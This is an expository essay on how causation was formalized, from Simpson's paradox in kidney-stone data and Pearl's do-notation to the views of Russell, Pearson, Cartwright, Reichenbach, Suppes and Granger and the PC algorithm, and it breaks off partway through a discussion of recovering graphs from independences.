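# How causation was formalized, how far the formalization succeeded, and what it teaches about formalizing agency

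## What it would mean to formalize causation

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as smoking and lung cancer. Most sciences look for causes, and people reason about them every day, but for most of the twentieth century causation had no agreed mathematical definition. To formalize a concept is to give it exact definitions and rules of inference, so that people who start from the same assumptions must reach the same conclusion. Mathematicians did this for probability in the first half of the twentieth century. For causation, the question is whether "X causes Y" can have a mathematical meaning that yields correct answers people did not already have, since a notation that only restated common sense would be formal but not useful.

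### The kidney-stone data

A study of kidney stone treatments shows the difficulty. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) covered 1,052 patients, including 350 who had open surgery and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a newer keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small incision. The researchers counted a treatment as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients and the keyhole operation, which cost about half as much, succeeded in 289.

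Dividing the patients by the size of their stones reverses the ranking:

| Patients | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery has the higher success rate in each group but the lower rate overall. This is possible because each figure in the bottom row is a weighted average of the two figures above it, and the weights differ between the columns. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 263 of the open-surgery patients had them, against 80 of the keyhole patients. The overall rate for open surgery is therefore close to its 73% for large stones, while the overall rate for the keyhole operation is close to its 87% for small stones. The groups differed because doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications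 except for patients with very large stones, as the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou explains in an online essay, *Confounding*.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) applies the term to any case where an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into groups. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

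A doctor cannot choose a treatment from the kidney-stone table alone, because whether she should go by the finer rows or the bottom row depends on what caused what. Suppose the researchers had recorded infections after the operation instead of stone size, and had found exactly the same counts, with "infection" in place of "large stones". Open surgery would then have led to infection in 263 of 350 patients, and those infections would be part of its effect. The doctor should then go by the bottom row and choose the keyhole operation, although the same numbers favour open surgery when the finer rows are stone sizes. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calculates a coefficient of effect for the real data under two assumptions. The coefficient is −0.057, against open surgery, if nothing influences both treatment and recovery, and +0.068, in its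 favour, if stone size influences both.

Teachers long used the paradox to show why people need statistics. In *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) remarked that they had recently begun using it to show the limits of statistical methods and the need for causal considerations.

### Observing and intervening

The bottom row of the table gives the chance of success among patients who had open surgery, but the doctor wants to know the chance of success if she performs open surgery on the patient in front of her. These quantities are different because doctors considered the size of the stone when they chose the treatment. Learning that a past patient had open surgery therefore gives some information about the size of that patient's stone, but deciding to perform open surgery on everybody would not make anyone's stone larger.

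The first quantity comes from observing and the second from intervening. Probability theory has a notation for the first, P(success | surgery), where the vertical bar means "given that we see". Pearl added a new symbol, *do*, and wrote the second as P(success | do(surgery)). An intervention in this sense sets a variable to a value from outside the system, replacing whatever normally determines that variable and leaving everything else working as before.

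*The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a public lecture from 1996 (Pearl, 2009), illustrates the gap with a lawn. Seeing that the grass is wet raises the probability that it rained, but wetting the grass with a hose does not, so P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain). People find this too obvious to mention, but a computer that lacks the distinction will infer rain from a smashed bottle if it has one rule for predicting wet grass from the smashed bottle and another for inferring rain from wet grass.

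When seeing and doing differ, the most common reason is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Stone size is a confounder of treatment and success, but it may not be the only one. In *Confounding*, Bottou raises the case of an experienced surgeon, whose availability could affect both the choice of operation and its result. If the study had recorded this, the ranking of the treatments might have reversed a second time, and nobody can tell from the published counts whether it would have. Random assignment removes this problem because a coin toss that decides the treatment is unrelated to stone size, the surgeon's availability or anything else about the case.

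### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, in which no path along the arrows returns to its start. In the kidney stone graph, arrows run from stone size to both treatment and success, and from treatment to success. The graph shows which variables should vary together, and how this changes when one conditions on a variable, meaning that one looks only at cases with the same value of it. Both can be worked out from three small patterns of arrows.

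In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B, and conditioning on B blocks the path. For example, a drug might lower the risk of heart disease only by producing a chemical in the blood. Taking the drug and staying healthy would be correlated, but among patients with the same level of the chemical, knowing who took the drug wouldn't help predict who stays healthy.

A fork, A ← B → C, has a common cause in the middle. People who sleep in their clothes wake up with headaches more often than others, because heavy drinking the night before leads to both. Among people who drank the same amount, the association vanishes, so here too conditioning on B blocks the path.

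A collider, A → B ← C, behaves in the opposite way. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses where the bell rang, the second coin shows heads two times in three, and it is certain to show heads if the first shows tails. Conditioning on the common effect makes the two independent causes dependent. The path through a collider is blocked unless one conditions on the collider or one of its effects.

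Pearl's rule of *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional") extends this to graphs of any size. Take two variables X and Y and a set Z of other variables. A path between X and Y is any sequence of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point. Z blocks a path if

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

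If Z blocks every path, then X and Y are d-separated given Z, and they must be statistically independent given Z. This step from arrows to probabilities relies on the causal Markov condition, the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. The reverse inference, from independence to d-separation, is less secure. Variables connected by an open path are normally dependent, but the influences along two paths can cancel. In Germund Hesslow's example, birth-control pills promote blood clots through a chemical and also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, which causes clots. If the two influences were exactly equal, pills and clots would look unrelated.

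In the kidney-stone graph, two paths connect treatment and success. One is the direct arrow, which is the effect the doctor cares about. The other is a fork through stone size, which influences both treatment and success. Conditioning on stone size blocks the fork and leaves the direct arrow intact, so the rows split by stone size are the right ones to read. Averaging them over the stone sizes of all the patients gives the effect for everybody. If the third variable is infection instead, the second path is a chain from treatment through infection to success, and conditioning on infection would hide part of the effect.

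The graph distinguishes variables that should be adjusted for from those that should not, which no measure of association can do. When Steven Julious and Mark Mullee discussed the kidney-stone reversal in 1994, they defined confounding as a case where exposure and outcome "are strongly associated with a third variable" (quoted in Charig 1995, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*). Stone size fits that definition, but so does infection in the imaginary version of the study, and so may a collider. Adjusting for either of the last two would give the wrong answer. The definition misses this difference because the difference is causal and the definition mentions only association. Better data cannot supply the distinction either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any data that a graph with a confounder generates could also have come from a graph in which the same variable lies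 between treatment and outcome.

### Four tests of success

There is no official standard for a successful formalization, but four tests cover most of what people have asked of one.

The first concerns expression. The formalism should let us state claims that we could not state before. Pearl's example is "mud does not cause rain". In the language of probability, we can write that mud and rain are dependent, but dependence is symmetric, so we cannot write that the influence runs only from rain to mud. With the *do* symbol, we can write Pearl's claim as P(rain | do(mud)) = P(rain).

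Notation alone is not enough, so the second test is whether answers can be derived by rule. Anybody can see that watering the lawn does not bring rain, but intuition fails in a graph of twenty variables, and a person should be able to derive the answer step by step, as in algebra. One sign that a procedure is mechanical is that a computer can carry it out. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) describes a small programming language in which the user supplies data and a causal graph and asks what would follow from an intervention. The program rewrites the question into ordinary probability calculations, or reports that no answer exists. Reporting that no answer exists matters as much as finding one, because a method that always produced a number would sometimes produce a baseless one.

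Third, independent attempts should agree. Computability is the classic case: in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined it in ways that look nothing alike, and the definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. This persuaded many people that the concept had been there to find. For causation there is a small instance of such agreement in Simpson's paradox itself. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works with potential outcomes, the values that a patient's outcome would take under each treatment, whether or not the patient receives it. The average effect τ in a population with two subgroups is then

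τ = π₁τ₁ + π₀τ₀,

where τ₁ and τ₀ are the effects in the subgroups and π₁ and π₀ are the subgroups' shares of the population. If both effects are positive, τ must be positive. The paradox can happen to associations but never to effects. Pearl proved a matching result with graphs: an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change who belongs to which subgroup. The proviso is explicit in Pearl's version and tacit in the formula, which gives each patient one fixed subgroup. It excludes the infection story.

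The last test of a formalism is experiment, since it could be expressive, mechanical and widely shared and still give wrong predictions about what happens when people act. In principle, one can check it by calculating an effect from observational data, then running the randomized trial and comparing the results. Opinions differ about how much the calculation is worth without the trial. Julious and Mullee concluded from the kidney stone data that "randomised trials are therefore necessary to demonstrate any treatment effect". Román replies, using a simplified version of the same data, that given a causal graph, one can estimate what a trial would find without running it. They can both be right, because an estimate that depends on the graph doesn't demonstrate the effect. If the surgeon's experience belongs in the graph but is missing from it, nothing in the calculation will reveal the omission.

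### Rival views of causation and of success

Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have taken six main positions on what there is to formalize. Bertrand Russell and Karl Pearson held that exact science does not need causes. Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes tried to define causes from facts about probability and time. Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin define a causal effect as a contrast between potential outcomes, and use randomized experiments to measure the average effect. Pearl treats causes as mechanisms, each written as an equation that stays the same when others change. James Woodward and other interventionists define a cause as a means of changing its effect, which critics call circular because intervening is itself a kind of causing. Pluralists such as Nancy Cartwright doubt that the word "cause" refers to any single relation.

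These camps also disagree about whether anyone has "successfully formalized" causation, and some of that disagreement extends even to Simpson's paradox, the formalism's showpiece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it uncontroversial that causal graphs let researchers separate causal from probabilistic claims far more generally and precisely than before, but leaves open whether Pearl has explained why the paradox surprises people. Pearl argues that people interpret the probabilities as causal effects, for which a reversal is impossible. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that the paradox is surprising even when nothing causal is involved. For example, big marbles may be red more often than small ones in each of two bags, but less often when the bags are combined. When Bandyopadhyay's group gave university students only the inequalities, just 12% recognized that the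 subgroup comparisons don't determine the overall one. This is evidence against Pearl's psychological explanation, but it doesn't affect the doctor's problem or the graph's role in solving it.

A deeper disagreement is about what a formalization is for. The arrows of a causal graph already mean "direct cause", and most philosophers now think that causation can't be defined from probabilities without using some causal notion. Anyone who wanted causation defined in non-causal terms will count that as failure. Pearl wanted a language to calculate in. He compared it to an abacus and said that it does not solve all the problems of causality. Such a language can be useful without defining its basic terms, just as geometry is useful without defining a point. But a doctor using a causal graph has to find out which arrows belong in it, while a geometer does not have to find out which points exist.

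## The view that science can do without causes

Around 1912, two British thinkers argued that exact science had no need of causes. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, wanted to replace causation with correlation. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and logician, argued that scientists in the most advanced fields had already stopped looking for causes because there were none to find. If they were right, a mathematics of causation would only formalize a confused idea.

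### Correlation in place of causation

Correlation was new at the time. In 1888 Francis Galton measured people's forearms and heads and asked how well either length predicts the other. With suitable scales on the axes of his graph, the slope of the best-fitting line measured this. The slope is 1 if the prediction is exact and 0 if it is no better than a guess, and swapping the axes doesn't change it. Decades later, in a passage Pearl quotes, Pearson recalled thinking that Galton had found a "category broader than causation, namely correlation, of which causation was only the limit". Correlation let psychology, medicine and sociology use mathematics even though they had few exact laws.

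Pearson gave his philosophical reasons in *The Grammar of Science* (1892), to which he added a chapter on the insufficiency of causation in 1911. Newton's law of gravitation describes how fast a stone falls, Pearson argued, but nobody has observed that it *must* fall. He thought that calling force the cause of its motion explains no more than calling a tree-god the cause of growth. We experience only a routine in which some things come before others, and even the routine is inexact. No two samples of a chemical are identical, and everything that happens is to some small extent a cause of everything else, so exactly the same causes never recur. "Same cause, same effect" is therefore an idealization, like a perfect surface in geometry. People find only that similar beginnings have more or less similar results, on a scale from complete independence to complete dependence. Causation is complete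 dependence, which nature may never reach, and correlation covers the rest of the scale. Pearson held that any scientific statement about how two things are related reduces to a contingency table, which counts how often each class of one occurs with each class of the other.

The kidney-stone figures form such a table, but the doctor could not choose a treatment from the counts alone. Pearson ran into a similar difficulty. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes his finding that a mixture of different groups will show a correlation even if there is none within any group. Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women have long skulls, that the same percentages have broad skulls, and that length and breadth are unrelated within each sex. In a collection with equal numbers of both sexes, 68% of the long skulls will be broad, compared with 32% of the others. Pearson called such correlations "spurious".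 Yet a long skull from the collection will usually be broad, so by the standard of the contingency table the correlation is as good as any other. Pearson's table did not contain the distinction he needed to call it spurious.

In practice Pearson was less strict than his book. According to Pearl's lecture, he never mentioned causation in his technical papers, but *Econometrics and Psychometrics* (Aldrich, 2010) describes one from 1896 that starts from causes. Pearson assumed there that bodily measurements depend on countless small "contributory causes", such as climate and nourishment, and that relatives resemble each other because they share some of them. He did not expect statistics to reveal what these causes were. His student Udny Yule wanted to learn about causes from statistics. Yule studied whether English districts that gave poor relief outside the workhouse had more paupers as a result.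 In 1895 he declined to call either the relief or the pauperism the cause of the other, and compared them to balls resting in a bowl, where the position of each depends on all the rest. By 1899 he was using regression to hold the age distribution and other factors constant, to find out whether changes in relief directly influenced pauperism.

*The Grammar of Science* may also have influenced Pearson's statistics less than people suppose, as *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* argues. But his suspicion of causes persisted after his death. Applied statisticians still write "risk factor" when they mean a cause. In *Causation and Statistical Inference*, Glymour traces this habit partly to Pearson and to Ronald Fisher, who invented the randomized experiment.

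### Russell's case against the law of causality

In a lecture of November 1912, *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Russell called the law of causality a relic, "surviving, like the monarchy, only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". The law was the principle that the same cause always has the same effect, which philosophers took to be a foundation of science.

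Russell first looked for a definition of causality and found three incompatible ones in a standard dictionary of philosophy. One called it a "necessary" connection between events, and defined the necessary as what is true and would be true under all circumstances. Russell objected that a statement such as "Charles I's head was cut off" is simply true. The phrase "under all circumstances" makes sense only for a formula with a blank in it, such as "if x is a man, x is mortal", where it means for every way of filling the blank. With this correction, the definition amounts to a law of regular succession: for any event e₁ there is an event e₂ and a time interval τ such that whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ.

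Another of the definitions was circular because it described one process as taking place "in consequence of" another. The remaining one required the effect to begin at the moment the cause ends. But between any two instants there are others, so a cause can touch its effect only if it lasts for some time. If it changes during that time, only its final part touches the effect, then only the final part of that part, and so on without end. If it doesn't change, nothing explains why the effect begins when it does and not sooner. Russell concluded that if there are causes and effects at all, an interval must separate them.

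That interval undermines the law of succession because something can happen during it to prevent the effect. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake could wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of anything else that could interfere, and eventually the entire surroundings. But the entire surroundings will almost certainly never occur again, so a law about them would be useless. Leaving some of them out would let the cause recur, but then it could fail to produce its effect. Russell accepted that stones break windows, and he thought that rules of this kind help a young science, which drops them as it improves. It replaces "bodies fall" with a calculation of how fast they fall, which depends on their shape, the density of the air, the latitude, the altitude and, in theory, the positions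 of the sun and moon.

In an advanced science, differential equations do this work. For bodies that attract each other by gravity, Newton's theory gives the acceleration of each body i as

d²xᵢ/dt² = Σⱼ G mⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) / |xⱼ − xᵢ|³,

where x is position, m is mass, G is a constant and the sum runs over all the other bodies j. The equation holds at every instant, although the arrangement of the bodies need never repeat. It also works in both directions of time. The positions and velocities at one instant fix the positions at every other instant, so an astronomer can calculate past eclipses from today's sky as well as future ones. The future therefore determines the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future, and nothing in the equation corresponds to a cause that produces its effect without the effect also producing it.

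Russell argued that a cause seems to determine its effect, but not the reverse, because we describe the effect less precisely. A man's death could have come about in many ways, for example, but "his death" is a vague description. If we instead take a dose of arsenic as the cause and the whole state of the world five minutes later as the effect, then one cause has many possible effects.

Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, distinguish two senses in which physics could be time-symmetric. In the first, a film of any physical process, run backwards, would show another process that the laws allow. They reject Russell's argument on this reading. In the second, the laws link the present to the past in the same way as to the future. They consider this reading closer to Russell's text and much better for his case. A law by which some quantity doubles every hour is symmetric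 only in the second sense. The present amount fixes all past and future amounts, but a backwards film would show the quantity halving, which the law forbids.

Patrick Suppes replied to Russell that nearly every issue of the *Physical Review* has an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. This is true, but it does not answer Russell's argument, which is about the equations of physics. Pearl observes that f = ma can be rearranged as m = f/a just as easily as a = f/m. Physicists say that force causes acceleration, and nobody says that the ratio of force to acceleration causes mass, but the equation does not support this distinction.

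### Effective strategies

The most influential reply came from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causes from the equations of physics or from correlations, both of which she called laws of association. But she argued that people still need causes to tell strategies that work from strategies that don't.

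Her example was a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. The company wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that it would be untrue to tell her "you'll live longer" if she bought a policy. Cartwright's *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009) indicated that the difference comes from who the customers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of professors and 60% of other people reach old age, whether or not they have a policy, and that professors make up 90% of policyholders but 10% of the population. Then 78% of policyholders reach old age, compared with 62% of the population. This large association would persist however much data were collected, but buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life.

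Cartwright proposed to call a strategy S effective for a goal G if

Σⱼ P(G | S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G | Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ),

where the Kⱼ are all the possible combinations of the other causes of G. In the insurance example the only Kⱼ are being a professor and not being one, both sides come to 62%, and the policy is ineffective. This is the same procedure as averaging the kidney-stone rows over the stone sizes of all the patients.

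Every term in the formula is an ordinary probability, but Cartwright argues that a follower of Pearson, who doesn't believe in causes, would not know which Kⱼ to put in. The graduate school at Berkeley once rejected a much higher proportion of women than of men. In most of its 85 departments, however, women did about as well as men, and in some they did better. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. Many people accept this as an answer to the charge that the admissions process discriminated. They would not accept it if the difference had vanished only when applicants were divided by their skill at roller skating, even if the arithmetic were identical, because roller skating isn't the kind of thing that causes rejection and applying to a crowded department is.

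Cartwright argued that irrelevant correlations can be stable over time and from sample to sample, and can pass any statistical test that people are willing to require in general. The insurance correlation is stable in this way. A correlation with roller skating therefore need not be an accident of limited data that would disappear from the true probabilities. Russell's own substitute for the law of causality does not help either. He was willing to call one event the cause of another if the second usually follows the first, and he accepted that night would then be the cause of day. By that standard, a TIAA policy could be a cause of long life.

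### Causes without causal physics

Cartwright inferred that causal laws are as objective as the facts about which strategies succeed. In her example, French canal builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps stops the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets does not. Both facts held whatever the builders believed or wanted. The philosopher Hartry Field found her case against giving up causal notions compelling, but he objected to her further claim that causal laws are truths left out of physics. That claim suggested to him some sort of causal fluid missing from the equations. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture marking the centenary of Russell's, takes up Field's view that the main problem is to reconcile Cartwright on strategy with Russell on physics.

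Some philosophers accept Russell's conclusion for fundamental physics only. Russell had criticized philosophers for telling physicists to look for causes when physics does not seek them. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, argue that by the same principle, philosophers should not tell epidemiologists or economists to stop looking. Russell could dismiss those sciences as immature because he expected them to become more like physics. Ross and Spurrett think that expectation was reasonable in 1913 but is wrong now. If epidemiology need not become like physics, its use of causes does not show that it is immature.

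Price tries to explain the direction of causation by the situation of people who make decisions. Russell had suggested that the past seems fixed, and the future open, only because we remember the past and not the future. Price replies that people do not know most of the past either. Someone who has not yet heard the result of yesterday's lottery still cannot do anything today to affect whether they won, and memory does not explain why. He prefers an idea from a 1929 manuscript by Frank Ramsey. An onlooker may treat a person's action as evidence about the past. For example, a clerk who sees Cartwright buy a TIAA policy can infer that she probably teaches at a college. But while she is deciding whether to buy it, she cannot treat her own choice as evidence about her profession. For her, the choice bears only on what comes later. Ramsey thought that the general difference between cause and effect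 arises from this situation.

Price's view explains why people who need a causal direction can use equations that have none. One objection is that it makes the direction of causation depend partly on deciders, while the tides presumably had causes before anyone existed to make decisions. Cartwright's example of the canal builders does not settle the matter, because Price can agree that the oil works whatever anyone believes. Cartwright and Price disagree about whether explaining that fact requires causal laws in addition to the physics and the standpoint of someone who acts.

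### Pearl's answer to Russell

Pearl has a different way to reconcile causes with symmetrical equations. A scientist normally models only part of the universe, so something outside the model can intervene on one of its variables. "A causes B" means that B would respond to an outside change in A, and "B causes A" means that A would respond to an outside change in B. These claims have different consequences even if the undisturbed system obeys a single set of equations. Pearl grants that causality disappears if the model covers the entire universe, because nothing is left outside to make the change.

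Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person whose eye and hand are both directed at an object. Taken as a whole, the scene is a mass of particles that obey symmetrical laws. If we study only the object, the movement of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study only the brain, the light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that the way we divide up the world determines the direction of cause and effect. The example doesn't quite support this, because the light reaches the eye and the hand moves the object at different times. Both causal statements can therefore be true together, and the division only determines which of them the model includes.

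Pearl's remark concedes Russell's claim about fundamental physics. Russell had even allowed an exception for systems he called "practically isolated", meaning that nothing likely to happen elsewhere would noticeably disturb them, and he regarded "A causes B" as the simplest case of such a system. But he thought isolated systems would have no theoretical importance once a science was finished. Since no science is finished, and no doctor has a model of the universe, his conclusion leaves nearly all actual uses of causation unaffected.

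Pearl's systems also have an advantage over Russell's, because Pearl's models must predict the effects of interventions. A barometer and the local weather may form a practically isolated system in which rain reliably follows a fall of the needle. Russell's description covers only this regularity, whereas Pearl's model must also predict that pushing the needle down by hand will not change the weather. Even in astronomy, intervention adds something to the equations. Pearl mentions that the theory of gravitation can be used to predict how the tides would change if a meteor hit the moon. But if one puts the moon in a different place today, the same equations also imply that it was in a different place yesterday. To treat the meteor as an outside intervention, one has to suspend the equations at the moment of impact, keep the past as it was and calculate only forwards.

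Pearl does not explain why the calculation should run only forwards. The laws remain as symmetrical as before inside a boundary drawn around the earth and moon, so the boundary alone does not explain why a change made today should alter tomorrow and not yesterday. Ramsey's point about decisions may explain this. Pearl's answer also needs someone or something outside the system to intervene, which is awkward for agents that are part of the world they are trying to model.

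## The view that causes can be defined from statistical dependence

Pearson wanted to replace causation with correlation. In the middle of the twentieth century, the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes tried instead to define causation in terms of correlation and time order. Their basic idea was that a cause makes its effect more probable. This avoids one of Russell's difficulties, because putting a penny in the ticket machine makes getting a ticket more likely even if an earthquake occasionally prevents the machine from issuing one. If the project had succeeded, "X causes Y" would have been shorthand for a statement about probabilities and times.

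One event can raise the probability of another without causing it. A storm is more probable when a barometer has fallen, but only because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Probability-raising is also symmetric, so a storm raises the probability that the barometer fell. A definition of causation based on statistical dependence therefore has to exclude dependence due to a common cause and distinguish cause from effect.

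### Reichenbach's common causes

Reichenbach's answer appeared in *The Direction of Time* (1956), which his wife Maria edited after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out its central claim. Suppose that two events A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), and that neither causes the other. Then, according to Reichenbach, they have an earlier common cause C such that

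P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C),
P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) P(B | not C),
P(A | C) > P(A | not C),
P(B | C) > P(B | not C).

The two equations mean that A and B are independent once we know whether C happened. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B. In his example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company usually eat together. In the encyclopedia's figures, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was bad, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

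Reichenbach could now define B as a cause of A if B happens before A, B raises the probability of A, and no event before or simultaneous with B screens off A from B. If the leading lady falls ill an hour before the leading man, her illness raises the probability of his from 17% to 43%, but it doesn't cause his illness because the bad food screens it off.

He also hoped to explain the direction of causation instead of assuming it. He claimed that many pairs of correlated events have an earlier event that screens them off and no later one, and that hardly any have a later one and no earlier one. The direction from cause to effect would then be the direction of this asymmetry. Frank Arntzenius objected in 1990 that under deterministic laws, the physical states that make up C evolve into a set of states after A and B, and being in that set screens off A from B just as well as C does. We might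 refuse to call the later states an event if they have nothing in common except their origin, but we have no general physical reason to expect that to be true in every case.

### Suppes's spurious causes

Suppes simply assumed that causes come first. As Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, put it, B is a *prima facie* cause of A if B occurs earlier and

P(A | B) > P(A).

One of his examples is a set of 818 people in a study of cholera inoculation. Of the whole group, 92% escaped the disease, but of the 279 who had been inoculated, 276 escaped, or 99%. Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera. A prima facie cause is *spurious* if the possibilities at some earlier time can be divided into exclusive and exhaustive events C₁, …, Cₙ such that, for every i,

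P(A | B and Cᵢ) = P(A | Cᵢ).

A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious. If the Cᵢ are levels of atmospheric pressure, the falling barometer is a spurious cause of the storm.

This works only if pressure is among the events under consideration. In a model that contains just the barometer and the storm, nothing screens off the barometer, so it counts as a genuine cause. But including every possible event would make real causes count as spurious. Suppose that after the cholera study somebody listed the exact birth times of the 749 people who escaped. Everybody born at a listed time escaped and everybody else fell ill, whether or not they were inoculated. Being born at a listed time also comes before inoculation, so it screens off inoculation and makes it a spurious cause. Suppes acknowledged that such artificial events can make any prima facie cause spurious if the probabilities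 are not zero or one. He proposed defining genuine causes relative to a given set of concepts. But choosing those concepts sensibly requires some idea of what might cause what, which the definition was supposed to provide.

A hidden event can also conceal a real cause. Spohn (1983), in *Probabilistic causality*, imagined that psychoanalysis delays recovery from a neurosis in rich patients and speeds it up in poor ones, so that overall it seems to make no difference. It would not be even a prima facie cause of recovery. Further facts could go on reversing the verdict, and Spohn saw that the process is sure to end only when no facts are left. He therefore let Z be everything that actually happened before the effect, apart from what happened at the time of the cause, and called A a direct cause of B if

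P(B | A and Z) > P(B | Z).

Cartwright's formula for effective strategies holds fixed only the other causes of an outcome, so using it requires causal knowledge. Spohn's definition avoids this requirement by holding the whole past fixed, but it faces the problem Russell raised about the law of causality. The whole past never occurs twice, so nobody can count how often the outcome follows it.

### Granger's test

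The economist Clive Granger gave the idea a form that people could use on data. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, counted a series of measurements X as a cause of another series Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond all other past information:

σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X).

Here U is all the information in the universe up to the previous period, U − X is the same information without X, and σ² is the variance of the error in the best prediction of Y. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, stated a version for two series that does not use variances: X does not cause Y if Y is independent of past X, given past Y. Spohn found that his own definition agrees almost perfectly with a general one that Granger published in 1980.

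In practice, researchers replace the universe with a few series. Thurman and Fisher (1988), in *Chickens, Eggs, and Causality, or Which Came First?*, used two, the numbers of eggs and chickens in the United States. They fitted the equation

eggsₜ = a₀ + a₁ eggsₜ₋₁ + … + aₖ eggsₜ₋ₖ + b₁ chickensₜ₋₁ + … + bₖ chickensₜ₋ₖ + errorₜ

with k ranging from one to four, and tested whether the b coefficients were all zero. If they are not, past chickens help to predict eggs, so chickens "Granger-cause" eggs. They then exchanged the two series and repeated the test. To conclude that one of them came first, they required causality in one direction only, and they found it from eggs to chickens. Diaz (2025), in *Which Came First, The Chicken or the Egg?*, got the same answer from quarterly Philippine data for 1980 to 2014, but no conclusive answer for ducks.

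The test detected that eggs cause hens, but not that hens also cause eggs. This is probably because past egg production already reflects the number of hens, so counting them adds little to the forecast. In a more extreme case that Granger noted, a series that is exactly predictable from its own past has no other causes by his definition, so if the tides were perfectly regular, the moon would not Granger-cause them.

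The test can also find a cause where there is none. In a data set of only barometer readings and storms, the readings improve the forecast of storms, so the barometer Granger-causes the storms. Granger warned that leaving out a third series that influences both can produce such "spurious causality". Adding a record of air pressure should correct the mistake, but if the record comes from a second barometer with its own errors, the first may still improve the forecast a little. For these reasons, Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, holds that a test on a few series cannot reveal causality unless they are provably all the variables there are, and complains that many studies claim to have found it using only two. *Granger Causality*, a page of instructions for the common statistics program EViews, explains that the term does not imply that one series is the effect of the other.

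### Recovering a graph from independences

In a book of 1993, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave up defining causation but kept the aim of inferring it from statistics. They treat "direct cause" as a basic notion and connect it to probability by two assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, on which d-separation also relies. For variables x₁, …, xₙ without hidden common causes, this is equivalent to

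P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ),

where "causes" means direct causes. The other assumption is *faithfulness*, that the only independences are those the Markov condition implies. It rules out exact cancellations, such as the one in Hesslow's example of birth-control pills and blood clots.

Given both assumptions, independences are evidence about arrows. The PC algorithm, named after its creators Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or given some of the others. It then searches for colliders, which fix the direction of some of the remaining links.

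Three variables are enough to show what this can achieve. Suppose that X and Z are each associated with Y, that X and Z are independent of each other, and that they become dependent given Y. The two coins and the bell fit this pattern. A computer that has only a table of the results will find the coins independent and put no link between them. If the bell were the middle of a chain or a fork, the coins would be correlated, so both arrows must point towards the bell:

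X → Y ← Z.

The computer has worked out the direction of causation without knowing which event came first.

Now suppose that X and Z are correlated but become independent given Y. Three graphs imply this pattern: the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, and the fork X ← Y → Z. The Markov condition gives each of them its own formula, but

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y),

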